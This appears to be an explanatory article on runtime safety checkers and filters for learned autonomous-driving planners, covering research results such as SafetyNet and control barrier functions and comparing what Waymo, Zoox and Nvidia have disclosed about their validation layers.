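A checker prevents far fewer dangerous trajectories when its failures share causes with the planner's, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 1,000 hours, and the checker misses one dangerous trajectory in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous trajectory gets through once in a million hours. Now suppose that one in 100 of the planner's dangerous proposals has a cause that also defeats the checker, such as a cyclist whom the shared perception software failed to detect. Dangerous trajectories then get through about once in 91,000 hours, and even a perfect checking rule would only improve that to once in 100,000.

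Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Two programs can share a computer, a power supply, a map or a camera. The 2019 paper, which SAE also lists as *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems*, extends the search for shared causes to the technological shortcomings of sensors and algorithms. For example, glare from low sun can cause a planner and a checker that share a camera to make errors at the same moment, even though the camera isn't broken.

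Decomposition also provides little evidence that the checker has the right rules. ISO (2018) states that the relevant part of the standard does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing has malfunctioned. A learned planner that misjudges a merge may be working as trained, with no malfunction. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) adds that the standard was written for vehicles with human drivers and for equipment such as airbags and stability control. The standard can support a decision to rely on the checker for safety, but the developer needs other evidence that the checker is adequate.

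### One planning cycle

The planner proposes one or more trajectories to the checker several times a second. The planner in *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), for example, produces 32 candidates.

The checker then has to predict where the car would go if it tried to follow each proposal. The car may miss the planner's points because it can't turn or slow down instantly. *DriveReferee* (2026) describes a checker that simulates each proposal using a steering controller and a simple model of the car's motion, then tests the simulated path.

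The checker also needs to predict where other road users will be. The simplest method is to assume that each one continues at its current velocity, as *Seeing Is Not Steering* does. More elaborate checkers use a separate prediction module, which may predict turns better but is harder to verify.

Next come the tests. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* there are five, and a candidate fails if it breaks any of them:

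- No corner of the car may go more than 0.5 m outside the free width.
- The car must stay at least 0.5 m from other road users.
- It must not drive in an oncoming lane.
- It must not cross the stop line at a red light.
- Its front bumper may go no more than 3 m beyond the free distance ahead.

*DriveReferee* tests only for collisions and leaving the drivable area, not for progress or comfort. A short list of tests is easier to verify but lets more bad driving through.

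If a trajectory passes, the control software starts to follow it. If it fails, the checker may alter it, for instance by keeping the path and lowering the speed, or discard it and let the planner choose among the remaining candidates. If no acceptable candidate remains, the car carries out a fallback. In each case, the car usually completes only the first fraction of a second of the trajectory before new sensor data arrive and the cycle starts again.

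### Keeping a fallback available

Testing each trajectory for collisions isn't enough, because a collision-free trajectory can still end with the car in a position where it can't avoid a collision.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary lorry. It can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 75 m to stop, ignoring any delay. Its checker tests each proposed trajectory for collisions over the next two seconds. When the lorry is 62 m away, the planner proposes to hold its speed. The car would cover 60 m in two seconds without hitting the lorry, so the checker approves the trajectory. A tenth of a second later, the lorry is 59 m away and the same proposal fails. The checker orders full braking, and the car hits the lorry at about 14 m/s. The checker worked as its designers intended at every cycle, but it kept approving trajectories after the car was too close to stop.

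A better checker approves the planner's proposal for the next tenth of a second only if the car could still brake to a stop afterwards. The car covers 3 m in that time and needs 75 m to stop, so it may hold its speed while the lorry is at least 78 m away. At 77 m the checker rejects the proposal, and the car brakes and stops with 2 m to spare.

Each time this checker approves a proposal, it also stores the braking manoeuvre it has just tested. If the next proposal is dangerous, or the planner crashes and proposes nothing, the car carries out the stored manoeuvre. A safe option at one cycle therefore guarantees one at the next. This property, called recursive feasibility, serves the same purpose as the inductive step in the RSS proof.

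*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes a general version called a model predictive safety filter. The filter accepts an action only if it can find a series of later actions that leads to a "safe terminal set", a set of states in which a known controller can keep the system indefinitely, despite any disturbance within assumed limits. For a car, the obvious choice is standing still, although a stationary car can still be hit from behind.

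As with RSS, the guarantee holds only while the road and other drivers stay within the assumed limits. Not every checker has this property. *Mosaic*, for example, uses its unverified emergency stop when no safe option is left.

### SafetyNet in simulation and in San Francisco

*SafetyNet*, which Matt Vitelli and colleagues at Toyota's Woven Planet published in 2021, tested a design of this kind on public roads. Its learned planner used detected objects, a detailed map, traffic light states and a route as inputs. The team trained it to imitate 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, and kept another 80 hours for testing. During training, they also shifted the car from its recorded position so that the planner would learn to recover from small errors.

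The checks fell into three groups. The car had to be physically able to follow the trajectory, within limits on acceleration, curvature and steering that the team had measured on real vehicles. The trajectory had to be legal, meaning it could not run a red light or stop sign, ignore right of way or leave the drivable surface. It also could not overlap with another road user's predicted position, or come too close to it in distance or time.

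When a trajectory failed, the software generated alternatives that followed the lane while holding speed, keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead or making an emergency stop. It ran the same checks on each and chose the acceptable one closest to the planner's original, so the car would make an emergency stop only if no other acceptable alternative was closer.

The simulation replayed 25-second recordings with the software driving the car. Other road users kept to their recorded paths but could change speed to avoid a collision. A collision meant coming within 5 cm of another road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road. The table gives the number of events per 1,000 simulated miles.

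| Event | Learned planner alone | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Many of the rejected trajectories cut corners or ignored how much room a large vehicle takes up. In one case, the checker stopped the car from hitting a bus that the planner had apparently treated as car-sized. A simple rule is good at catching plain geometric mistakes like these.

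The 95% fall in collisions is impressive, but the planner alone had a very poor record, with a collision every 11 miles. With the checker, it still had one about every 217 miles, although some of these would have been near-contacts with the edge of the road. A planner that already allowed for the length of a bus would make fewer easily corrected mistakes, so the same rules would probably reduce its collisions by a smaller percentage.

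The simulation also relied on recorded perception output to represent the world. If the perception software had missed a pedestrian in the original drive, that pedestrian would have been absent from the simulation, so no collision with them could have been counted. The 95% therefore measures how well the checker corrects bad planning when perception is right. Because the simulated drivers could slow down for the car, some dangerous moves that would cause a collision on a real road may not have caused one in the simulation.

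Vitelli and colleagues trained other versions of the planner on 5, 50 and 150 hours of data. Planners trained on less than 50 hours drove erratically by themselves, but with the checker every version had few collisions. The researchers saw this as a benefit, since a team could safely test an immature planner on the road. It also means that a team can learn little about how good the learned planner is from a low collision rate for the whole system.

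In San Francisco, the system drove more than 150 miles with safety drivers on board. It merged, gave way to pedestrians and steered around parked cars. The fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time, which is high for a backup, so the quality of its own driving matters. The distance is too short to confirm the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, because a car with that rate would have about an even chance of driving 150 miles without a collision.

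*SafetyNet* also reports a simulated failure that shows why recursive feasibility matters. An approved trajectory took the car close to the dividing line, and an oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed. By then the fallback could no longer provide a comfortable gap. The checks did not limit how close the car could come to the edge of its lane, and did not fully allow for errors in predicting other drivers.

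### Control barrier functions

SafetyNet's checker either accepts a trajectory or replaces it. A control barrier function works more gradually, by tightening the limits on the car as it gets closer to danger. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the boundary. Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, give the standard requirement, which is that the car can always choose an action for which

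ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that equals zero when h is zero and increases with h. The condition allows h to fall quickly when the car is far from the boundary but prevents it from falling once the car reaches the boundary. A car that starts safe and always meets the condition therefore stays safe, a property known as forward invariance.

Suppose the car ahead is travelling at a steady 10 m/s and the gap must stay above 5 m. Then h is the gap minus 5. If the following car's speed is v, h changes at a rate of 10 − v. With α(h) = 0.5 × h, the condition becomes

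v ≤ 10 + 0.5 × (gap − 5)

At a gap of 25 m, the following car may travel at up to 20 m/s. At 15 m the limit is 15 m/s, and at 5 m it is 10 m/s, the same speed as the car ahead. If the planner outputs 18 m/s at a gap of 15 m, the filter reduces it to 15 m/s, the closest permitted value. If the planner outputs 12 m/s, the filter leaves it unchanged.

This version is too simple for a real car, which can't change speed instantly. As the limit falls from 20 m/s, the car has to brake at 5 m/s² to stay within it, which is hard but possible. If the engineers had used 1 instead of 0.5, the limit at 25 m would be 30 m/s, and staying within it would require braking at 20 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. This version also fails if the car ahead brakes sharply, because the limit then drops faster than the following car can slow down.

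The remedy is to include both stopping distances in h:

h = gap − v² ÷ (2b) + v_f² ÷ (2b_f)

where v_f is the speed of the front car, and b and b_f are the braking rates of the rear and front cars. With both cars at 20 m/s, b = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s², h reaches zero at a gap of 25 m. If both cars brake at those rates, h stays constant, so full braking always satisfies the condition. The result is close to an RSS rule with no response time, and it depends on the same guesses about brakes and grip.

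Ku and Lyu apply the method to a diffusion planner, a learned model that starts with random noise and refines it into a trajectory over many steps. Their filter corrects the trajectory at every step, so the planner can adapt to each correction. The filter changes the car's speed but not its path. In one of their examples, a competing filter that could steer avoided the oncoming cars by swerving into the oncoming lane.

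They tested it in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded city driving, on the 68 scenes in which the unfiltered planner had crashed. The filter cut the collision rate from 100% to 10.29%, while five other methods left it between 74% and 89%. Because the planner had already failed in all of these scenes, they can't show whether the filter causes new collisions elsewhere. Results on wider test sets are more reassuring, with the overall driving score, which runs from 0 to 1, rising from 0.83 to 0.88 on one set and from 0.69 to 0.78 on a harder one. The filtered system needed five times as much computing time and produced only two plans a second.

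The guarantee is weaker than the paper's word "certifiable" suggests. The proof that a permitted speed always exists assumes the car can choose a speed of zero, with no limit on how quickly it can stop. The software also relaxes the constraint when it can't be met exactly.

### Checks based on what others could do

Reachability analysis considers everything other road users could do within assumed limits, instead of what they will probably do. If a pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s, after one second she could be anywhere within 2 m of where she started. The checker computes this region for each moment and rejects any trajectory that would take the car into it.

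The regions grow with time. After five seconds, the pedestrian could be anywhere within 10 m, and the regions around a few people on the pavement would block the whole street. The checker can avoid this by testing only the next short stretch of the plan followed by a full stop, since it then needs to know where people could be only until the car stops. Ku and Lyu mention two recent systems that validate learned plans with reachability analysis and switch to a backup when they predict a collision. They object that the backup is often emergency braking, which can be dangerous in dense traffic.

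A related method works backwards from the collision. It computes every state from which the car could still avoid a crash, even if others behaved in the worst way allowed. That would give the checker an exact boundary, but the amount of computation soon becomes very large as more vehicles and variables are added. Model predictive safety filters avoid much of this advance computation by searching for a safe way out while the system is running, which requires more computing on board.

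### Training with or without the filter

SafetyNet added its checker only after the planner had learned to drive. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe how, with this arrangement, the controller can keep issuing commands that would cross a limit while the filter keeps blocking them, which produces a jerky back-and-forth movement called chattering. In a car, this could mean repeatedly accelerating towards a slower vehicle and braking again.

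They compared this approach with reinforcement learning in which the filter is active from the start. Their tests used a small drone, both simulated and real. They let the filter correct the policy's actions during training, began each attempt from a state that the filter could keep safe, and subtracted a penalty for each correction:

adjusted reward = reward − α × (proposed action − corrected action)²

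If the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² and the filter brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the difference is 4 m/s² and the penalty is 16α. A smaller correction brings a much smaller penalty, so the policy learns to avoid corrections and to keep the unavoidable ones small. The researchers found that the drone learned from fewer attempts, stayed within its limits during training, performed better at the end and chattered less.

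There is also a theoretical argument for training with the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) claims to prove that the filter need not lower a policy's final performance. The proof applies to long-run performance under the paper's assumptions, and in practice a filter that blocks safe actions would still reduce performance. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of robots, reports that policies trained with a filter learn to "cooperate" with it by choosing tactics that avoid needless overrides.

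The drawback is that a policy may come to depend on its filter. If the filter blocks every dangerous action in training, the policy never crashes and may not learn to avoid crashes. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept this because they assume that the filter will always be running, which is reasonable for a drone flying within known limits. In a car, a working filter can still fail to react to a pedestrian whom perception has missed, and a policy that depends on the filter may not have learned to drive cautiously. This dependence would also weaken the argument from independence under ISO 26262, since the planner would be least safe in situations where the checker usually intervened during training. The penalty for corrections helps because it trains the policy to act safely before the filter intervenes.

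Some newer filters are themselves learned. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy through a learned filter and proves a safety result for the ideal filter, but states that the learned one only approximates it, so the proof does not cover the controller that actually runs. A learned filter may work well, but it lacks the main advantage of the Simplex design, a simple part that engineers could verify.

### Results with newer planners

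Since late 2025, several groups have added filters to learned driving models without retraining the models. The results usually show fewer collisions, but some also show how much a filter can reduce a vehicle's progress along its route.

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) added five rules to TransFuser v6, an end-to-end driving model. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Each rule limits the throttle, brakes or steering, and the guard changes the model's command to the nearest one that satisfies all the limits. The obstacle rule uses an RSS-style stopping distance.

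The researchers tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a simulated benchmark of rare hazards. Its routes come in pairs, one with objects typical of training data and one with the same hazard in an unfamiliar form. With the guard, the share of unfamiliar routes completed without a serious failure rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%. But the car drove too slowly on 92.0% of routes, up from 72.3%, and more routes ran out of time. The figures for the unguarded model come from a public leaderboard, not the researchers' own runs, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

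On routes that suited the model's training, the guard slightly reduced the success rate, from 93.3% to 92.3% on Fail2Drive and from 99.0% to 94.8% on another benchmark, Bench2Drive. A guard that can only restrict a model can do little to improve its driving when it already drives well.

This guard is also less independent than the checker in a Simplex design, because it gets most of its information about the scene from the same network that produces the driving command. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues partly make up for this with a radar check that reacts to any solid object, whether or not the network recognises it. In one test, the model accelerated the vehicle towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard stopped it.

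*AutoAgent0* (2026) also uses Fail2Drive. It separates the effects of checking, better perception and a better fallback by adding them one at a time to SparseDriveV2, a learned planner.

| Configuration | Collisions per route | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With a rule-based check | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With a separate perception module as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
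| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |

The rule-based check alone prevented nearly four-fifths of the collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes because it often stopped and had no other plan. The separate perception module improved both figures by finding missed objects and removing ones that weren't there. Recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or steering around an obstacle, let the car complete many more routes but almost tripled the collisions, because trying to get past an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it.

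*AutoAgent0* made a separate comparison using RSS as the rule. Braking whenever the safe distance was violated raised the average driving score from 66.7 to 69.5 but cut the share of successful routes from 63.8% to 55.6%. The comparison did not isolate the effect of RSS, because the software replaced the planner's trajectory only when the alternative scored higher on a general measure of driving quality.

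The full system's benefit also depended on the planner beneath it. Success rose by 37 percentage points for the weakest of three planners, by 20 for SparseDriveV2 and by only 5.3 for the strongest. This supports the suspicion that SafetyNet's 95% was due in large part to a weak planner.

*DriveSafer* (2026) reports a similar gain on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned trajectories in recorded scenes. Its system scored zero on 340 of 12,146 scenes, compared with 653 for an earlier planner, DiffusionDrive. The system is trained with safety penalties and also substitutes another trajectory when the first would leave the road, so the improvement can't be credited to checking alone.

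Researchers have also added filters to vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into physical actions. *VLSA* (2025) put a control barrier function beneath one of these models on simulated robot arms, and the collision avoidance rate rose from 18.7% to 77.9%. Obstacles on a table are much easier to describe than traffic, yet the arm still collided more than a fifth of the time.

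*AutoAgent0* uses a general vision-language model to choose a recovery manoeuvre after the checker has rejected every proposal from the planner. A rule-based check still has to approve the choice, so the design keeps a simple component in charge of a complex one. But the model takes seconds to answer, and a car at 15 m/s would travel tens of metres in that time. On a real road, the model might help a stopped car get moving again, but it would be too slow to prevent an imminent crash.

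## What Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia say they have built

Companies that put such software in cars on public roads publish much less about it than the research groups behind most of these filters, which publish their rules and count the crashes that remain. Waymo, the robotaxi company Zoox and Nvidia have each described a second layer of software that can overrule a learned driving model, but the details come from blog posts, patents, job adverts and a keynote speech. None of the companies has fully disclosed the four facts needed to compare these layers: what the layer checks, where it gets its information about the road, whether it uses written rules or learned models, and what the car does after the layer overrules the driving model.

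### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's robotaxis drive at Level 4. A large learned model proposes trajectories, and a separate layer in the car checks every one. Waymo said in August 2026 that this layer checks them against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws" and acts as a backstop when a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision.

This resembles the checker in a Simplex design, but Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it is not simply a hard-coded rule. Waymo doesn't explain how the learned and fixed parts work together, and its description is consistent with at least two designs that have different guarantees.

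In one design, learned models supply the inputs to a written rule. Suppose the rule requires the car to be able to stop before it reaches anyone likely to step into the road. A car travelling at 12 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 12 m to stop. A woman is standing at the kerb 10 m ahead, but a learned model predicts that she will stay there, so the car passes the check and keeps its speed. Engineers can verify the arithmetic, but not the prediction that the result depends on.

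In the other design, a learned model evaluates the whole trajectory. Its training could cover physical limits and traffic laws, but the check would be "hard" only in the sense that the planner can't override the result, and nobody could prove that the result was correct.

Either kind of check needs a description of the road, which could come from the main model that Waymo described in December 2025. One part of the model combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A slower vision-language model adds information about unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A "World Decoder" uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car. These parts exchange embeddings, so Waymo can train the whole model end to end. Embeddings are lists of numbers that people can't read directly, but the model also produces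 explicit objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. A checker can compare a trajectory with those.

The World Decoder also outputs what Waymo calls signals for trajectory validation. Waymo describes the validation layer as separate and independent, but if the layer relies on these signals, it shares some of the main model's mistakes. Using three types of sensor gives some protection when one fails, but not when the software that combines their data makes an error. Waymo hasn't said whether the layer has its own perception.

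Waymo also hasn't said what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory. It might try another one, slow down or stop in its lane, and these carry very different risks. The company hasn't given a figure for how often the layer intervenes.

Waymo's system also includes a "Critic", which reviews driving in simulation and in records from the road, and flags poor behaviour so that Waymo can improve the model. Waymo doesn't describe it as a safeguard that can stop a car about to crash.

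### Why Waymo rejects pure end-to-end driving

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate, producing convincing output with no basis in fact. Someone using a chatbot can reload the page and try again, but a car can't undo what it has just done. Thirumalai said Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they couldn't meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. The company adds in its August post that people can't easily see how such a system reaches a decision.

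Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week, so even rare errors will happen regularly. In a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, an error that occurs once in 10 million miles will happen about every two and a half weeks, while a company testing 20 cars might never see it.

Thirumalai gave no figures for how far the pure systems fell short, so outsiders can't judge whether newer models would do better. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the argument. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with years of testing and driving data. It adds that rapid progress in AI could still prove Waymo wrong.

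The objection also applies to Waymo's own design, because an AI-based validation layer can hallucinate too, and outsiders don't know how much it shares with the planner. Waymo directs the objection only at networks that turn raw images directly into steering commands. A rival could instead train a model end to end, have it output a trajectory, and put a checker beneath it. The objection supports adding a check to a learned planner, such as Waymo's own.

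### Zoox's collision checker

Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals, so passengers can't take over in an emergency. In August 2026, as it began charging for rides in Las Vegas, it published a safety case framework, which explains how it argues that its vehicles are safe enough to use. Zoox describes the usual chain of perception, prediction, planning and control, plus a layer that checks the planned trajectory for collisions using "its own perception and algorithms".

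This is the clearest claim of independence that any of the three companies makes. If the main software overlooks a cyclist, the checker may still detect her.

The checker also combines written rules with machine learning. Zoox's job advert *Software Engineer* (2026) describes a Collision Avoidance System that runs in parallel with the main AI and looks for imminent collisions along the car's intended path. It processes raw sensor data with "geometric, interpretable algorithms and deep learning". A geometric method might test whether several lidar points lie in the strip of road the car is about to cover. It would not need to recognise the object, so it could react to a fallen wardrobe as readily as to a car. A learned model might then help to distinguish the wardrobe from a cloud of exhaust. Zoox doesn't say how it divides the work between the two methods, or which takes priority when their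 results conflict.

Zoox's checker runs separate software, but Zoox's descriptions suggest that it reads the vehicle's ordinary sensors. If so, heavy spray could blind both the checker and the main software. An older Zoox job advert on Climatebase lists lidar, radar, cameras and long-wave infrared, which registers heat, as inputs to the system. The variety should help, since a person who is invisible to a camera at night may still show up in infrared.

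Zoox says it follows ISO 26262 for the vehicle platform, including the sensors, computers and firmware. But it gives no integrity level for the collision checker, so it is unclear whether the company relies on decomposition to justify using a learned planner.

### The fallback in Zoox's patent

Zoox's framework gives little detail about what happens after the checker finds a problem, beyond that it can intervene. An older patent, *Collision avoidance system with trajectory validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2021), is more specific. Zoox applied for the patent, US 11,104,332, in December 2018. A continuation with the same title (King, Packer and colleagues, 2022) describes how the design works.

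The main system sends the checker two trajectories, the one it wants to follow and a contingency, such as a gentle stop. The checker works out the car's position for itself, detects objects and predicts their paths, possibly by assuming that they continue in a straight line. It then tests each trajectory on four points:

- The main system must have produced it recently.
- It must be consistent with the car's position and heading.
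- The car must be physically able to follow it.
- It must not bring the car and an object to the same place at the same time.

The age test catches a fault that a collision test could miss. If the main computer freezes for two seconds while the car is moving at 15 m/s, the car travels 30 m while its last trajectory goes out of date. That trajectory may be useless even if it doesn't cross any object's path.

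The response to a predicted collision depends on how close the collision is. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and its main system has missed a pedestrian standing in the car's path. The numbers are illustrative and ignore delays.

At 60 m, the collision is four seconds away. The checker lets the car continue but warns the main system, which still has time to correct its trajectory. If nothing has changed at 45 m, three seconds away, the checker switches to the contingency. A gentle stop at 3 m/s² takes 37.5 m, so the car stops in time.

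If the pedestrian first appears at 30 m, the gentle stop would hit her, so the checker generates its own trajectory, for example by keeping the planned steering and braking harder. At 5 m/s² the car stops in 22.5 m. If she appears at 12 m, braking can't prevent the collision, but the car still brakes as hard as it can. At 8 m/s² it hits her at about 5.7 m/s instead of 15 m/s. Under the patent, the car can also tighten the seat belts.

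Warning the main system first should reduce needless interventions, but only if the warning period ends early enough. A three-second threshold leaves room for a gentle stop at 15 m/s. At 30 m/s, the car would be 90 m from the pedestrian but need 150 m to stop gently, so it would have to brake at 5 m/s² or more. King and colleagues don't specify a threshold, and a sensible one would depend on speed.

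They also describe a checker that keeps control until a remote operator releases it. This stops the car from switching back and forth between a faulty trajectory and a fallback, but a car stopped in traffic may have to wait for someone to respond. In a later Zoox patent application, Laurense, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) describe a quicker return to normal driving. While the car slows on an alternative trajectory, the software plans a new one from the car's current state, and the car follows it once the original problem has gone.

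A patent protects a range of possible designs, and a company doesn't have to use any of them. The 2018 patent covers a checker with no AI, one with a different learned model from the main system's, and one with the same model. The 2026 job advert shows that Zoox chose a mixture of geometric and learned methods. No comparable source confirms that its robotaxis follow the patent's order of fallbacks, or shows who releases the car afterwards.

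### Nvidia's second driver

Nvidia supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. The car runs two complete sets of driving software, known as stacks, so its safeguard is much larger than a checker. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described the arrangement in a speech at the CES trade show in January 2026, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*.

The first stack, Alpamayo, is an end-to-end model that turns camera images into driving commands and outputs reasons for its next actions. Nvidia trained it on human driving and synthetic video. Huang conceded that nobody could know it was perfectly safe without driving it forever, so Nvidia added a second stack, which he called "classical" and "fully traceable". That stack took five to seven years to build. Both run at once. A "policy and safety evaluator" gives control to Alpamayo when its confidence that Alpamayo can handle the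 situation safely is high enough, and to the classical stack otherwise.

Press reports make the second stack sound more like a set of fixed rules than Huang did. TechInformed calls it "rules-based". UA.News' *Mercedes-Benz to launch urban driver assistance system in 2027*, relaying a report in The Verge, describes a "deterministic" safety layer, which always gives the same output for the same input. A trained network can also be deterministic, and a traceable stack can combine learned perception with hand-written planning rules. Nvidia hasn't said how much of the classical stack is learned, or whether the evaluator is.

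The evaluator also seems to do a different job from the checkers at Waymo and Zoox, which test a trajectory. Huang said it judges which stack should drive, but not whether it also tests each trajectory for collisions. If it relies mainly on Alpamayo's own confidence, it will miss the cases in which the model is wrong with high confidence. The driving model that accelerated towards a painted wall in Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' test may have been one of these cases. An evaluator that compared the two stacks' trajectories could catch such a mistake, because the classical stack might be braking while Alpamayo accelerated. Huang said that the stacks mirror each other, which could mean that the evaluator makes this comparison, but he didn't explain.

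According to Nvidia's announcement, the classical stack builds on Halos, the company's safety system, which keeps the car within defined safety limits. The announcement doesn't list those limits or mention the Safety Force Field, Nvidia's published collision rule, so it is unclear whether that rule runs in the car.

Handing over to a second driving stack lets the car continue its journey, which an emergency stop does not. But the evaluator hands over when the situation is difficult, and the stack that takes over is, in Huang's words, "simpler". A simpler stack may still be safer if it slows down and leaves more room. Nvidia hasn't said whether the evaluator makes sure the classical stack will still have a safe path when it takes over.

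The two stacks probably share sensors as well, though Nvidia hasn't disclosed which ones each stack uses. Fakti.bg's *Mercedes launches MB.Drive Assist Pro in Germany* lists ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar. If the classical stack makes good use of the radar, it could detect a vehicle that glare hides from the cameras.

### Still a driver-assistance system

Mercedes is selling a Level 2 system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, which Huang's talk of autonomous cars can obscure. Mercedes-Benz chief executive Ola Källenius called it "a very sophisticated level two system" in Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026). Mercedes has also used the term "Level 2++", but La Rocco points out in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that no standard includes it.

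The launch is late. Huang expected the car on American roads in the first quarter of 2026 and in Europe in the second. *Mercedes Now Available With Hands-Free Highway Driving In The U.S* (Rivers, 2026) reported in mid-November 2026 that, despite its headline, customers in California would get access late in the year, with a wider release in early 2027. *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026) reported on 20 November that Germany's motor transport authority had approved the system. Selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich will get it in December, and Mercedes plans a general launch in Germany in the first half of 2027.

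Mercedes already offers a similar system in China, but *Mercedes bringt neuen Fahrassistenten in die USA* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Momenta developed it with Mercedes. That system's record therefore can't show how well Nvidia's evaluator works.

Journalists who have tried the new features describe mostly cautious driving with some lapses. La Rocco rode through central Berlin, where the car handled manoeuvring lorries, cargo bikes and roadworks, but once turned right so assertively that a cyclist had to swerve around it. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes a test of a separate Mercedes feature for motorways. The car tried to change lanes into the path of a fast-approaching vehicle, and the journalist had to grab the wheel. Engadget doesn't say whether this feature uses both of Nvidia's stacks. Even when both are running,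 someone in the car can't easily tell which one is controlling it, so test drives reveal little about the evaluator.

### What outsiders have checked

No outside organisation appears to have published a test of any of these three layers. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that Zoox's framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification, although experts can examine it now that it is published. The Next Web (2026) calls the separate checker unusual, but relies on Zoox's own description of it.

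The German approval shows that Mercedes satisfied a regulator under the UN rules for driver assistance. Ashby reports no separate test of the evaluator. Nvidia also cites the CLA's five-star rating from Euro NCAP, which tests new cars for safety, and says the car's active safety features contributed to it. That rating predates Mercedes's approval to offer the point-to-point system in Germany, and it doesn't show whether the evaluator chooses the right stack.

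Crash rates for the whole vehicle can't show how well each layer works on its own. A direct test would feed each layer dangerous and harmless trajectories, hide some objects from the main perception software, and count the misses and false alarms. Zoox may have some of these figures, since it advertised in 2026 for an engineer to develop measures of how well its Collision Avoidance System performs. Zoox's framework includes an overall estimate of risk but no results for the checker alone.

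| | Waymo | Zoox | Nvidia in the Mercedes CLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE level | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| What the layer checks | Every proposed trajectory, against physical limits, traffic laws and collision risk | The planned trajectory, for collisions | Whether the end-to-end stack can handle the situation; any trajectory test undisclosed |
| Source of perception | Undisclosed; the main model produces validation signals | Its own software, probably with shared sensors | Undisclosed |
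| Rules or learning | Both; division undisclosed | Geometric methods and deep learning; division undisclosed | "Classical" second stack; evaluator's method undisclosed |
| After a rejection | Undisclosed | Can intervene; the patent describes a contingency, then the checker's own trajectory, then maximum braking | The classical stack drives |
| Published outside test of the layer | None found | None found | None found |

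## The case for learning collision avoidance from data

Tesla and Wayve argue that a driving model should learn to avoid collisions the same way it learns to steer, from examples of driving. They say hand-written avoidance rules can cover only the dangers engineers have thought of. Waymo disagrees, and told Axios that purely end-to-end systems can't meet its safety standard. But Waymo also relies on a large learned model, so the companies differ mainly over how many rules engineers should still write by hand.

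Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that drives using eight cameras. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety data compiled to request an exemption from European rules, describes a neural network trained to imitate good human driving. The document lists collision avoidance and safe following distances among the "natural emergent properties" of this training, meaning that nobody programmed them. Human drivers almost always avoid collisions, so a model that copies them closely enough should too.

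### Judgements that are hard to write down

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, explained the company's reasoning in an October 2025 post. Tesla used separate modules at first because they were easier to debug. He told a conference that Tesla gave them up because "codifying human values was really difficult" (Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

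His main example is a large puddle, described in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), which includes a translation of the post. The car can drive through the water or go around it by crossing into the oncoming lane. Crossing is normally dangerous, but here the road is visible far enough ahead to show that nobody is coming. The choice is easy for a person looking at the scene, but a programmer would struggle to write rules for it. Elluswamy compares such choices to the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he wrote that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems".

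Part of the puddle problem is easy to turn into a rule. Suppose the detour takes the car through 50 m of the other lane at 10 m/s. That takes five seconds, in which an oncoming car at 15 m/s would cover 75 m, so the detour needs about 125 m of clear road, plus a margin. A rule for how bad the puddle is would be harder to write. The puddle may be shallow or hide a pothole, and driving through it may soak people at a bus stop. An engineer would have to give each of these a number and decide how to combine them. A model trained on recordings can copy the trade-off that many drivers made, without anyone setting the numbers.

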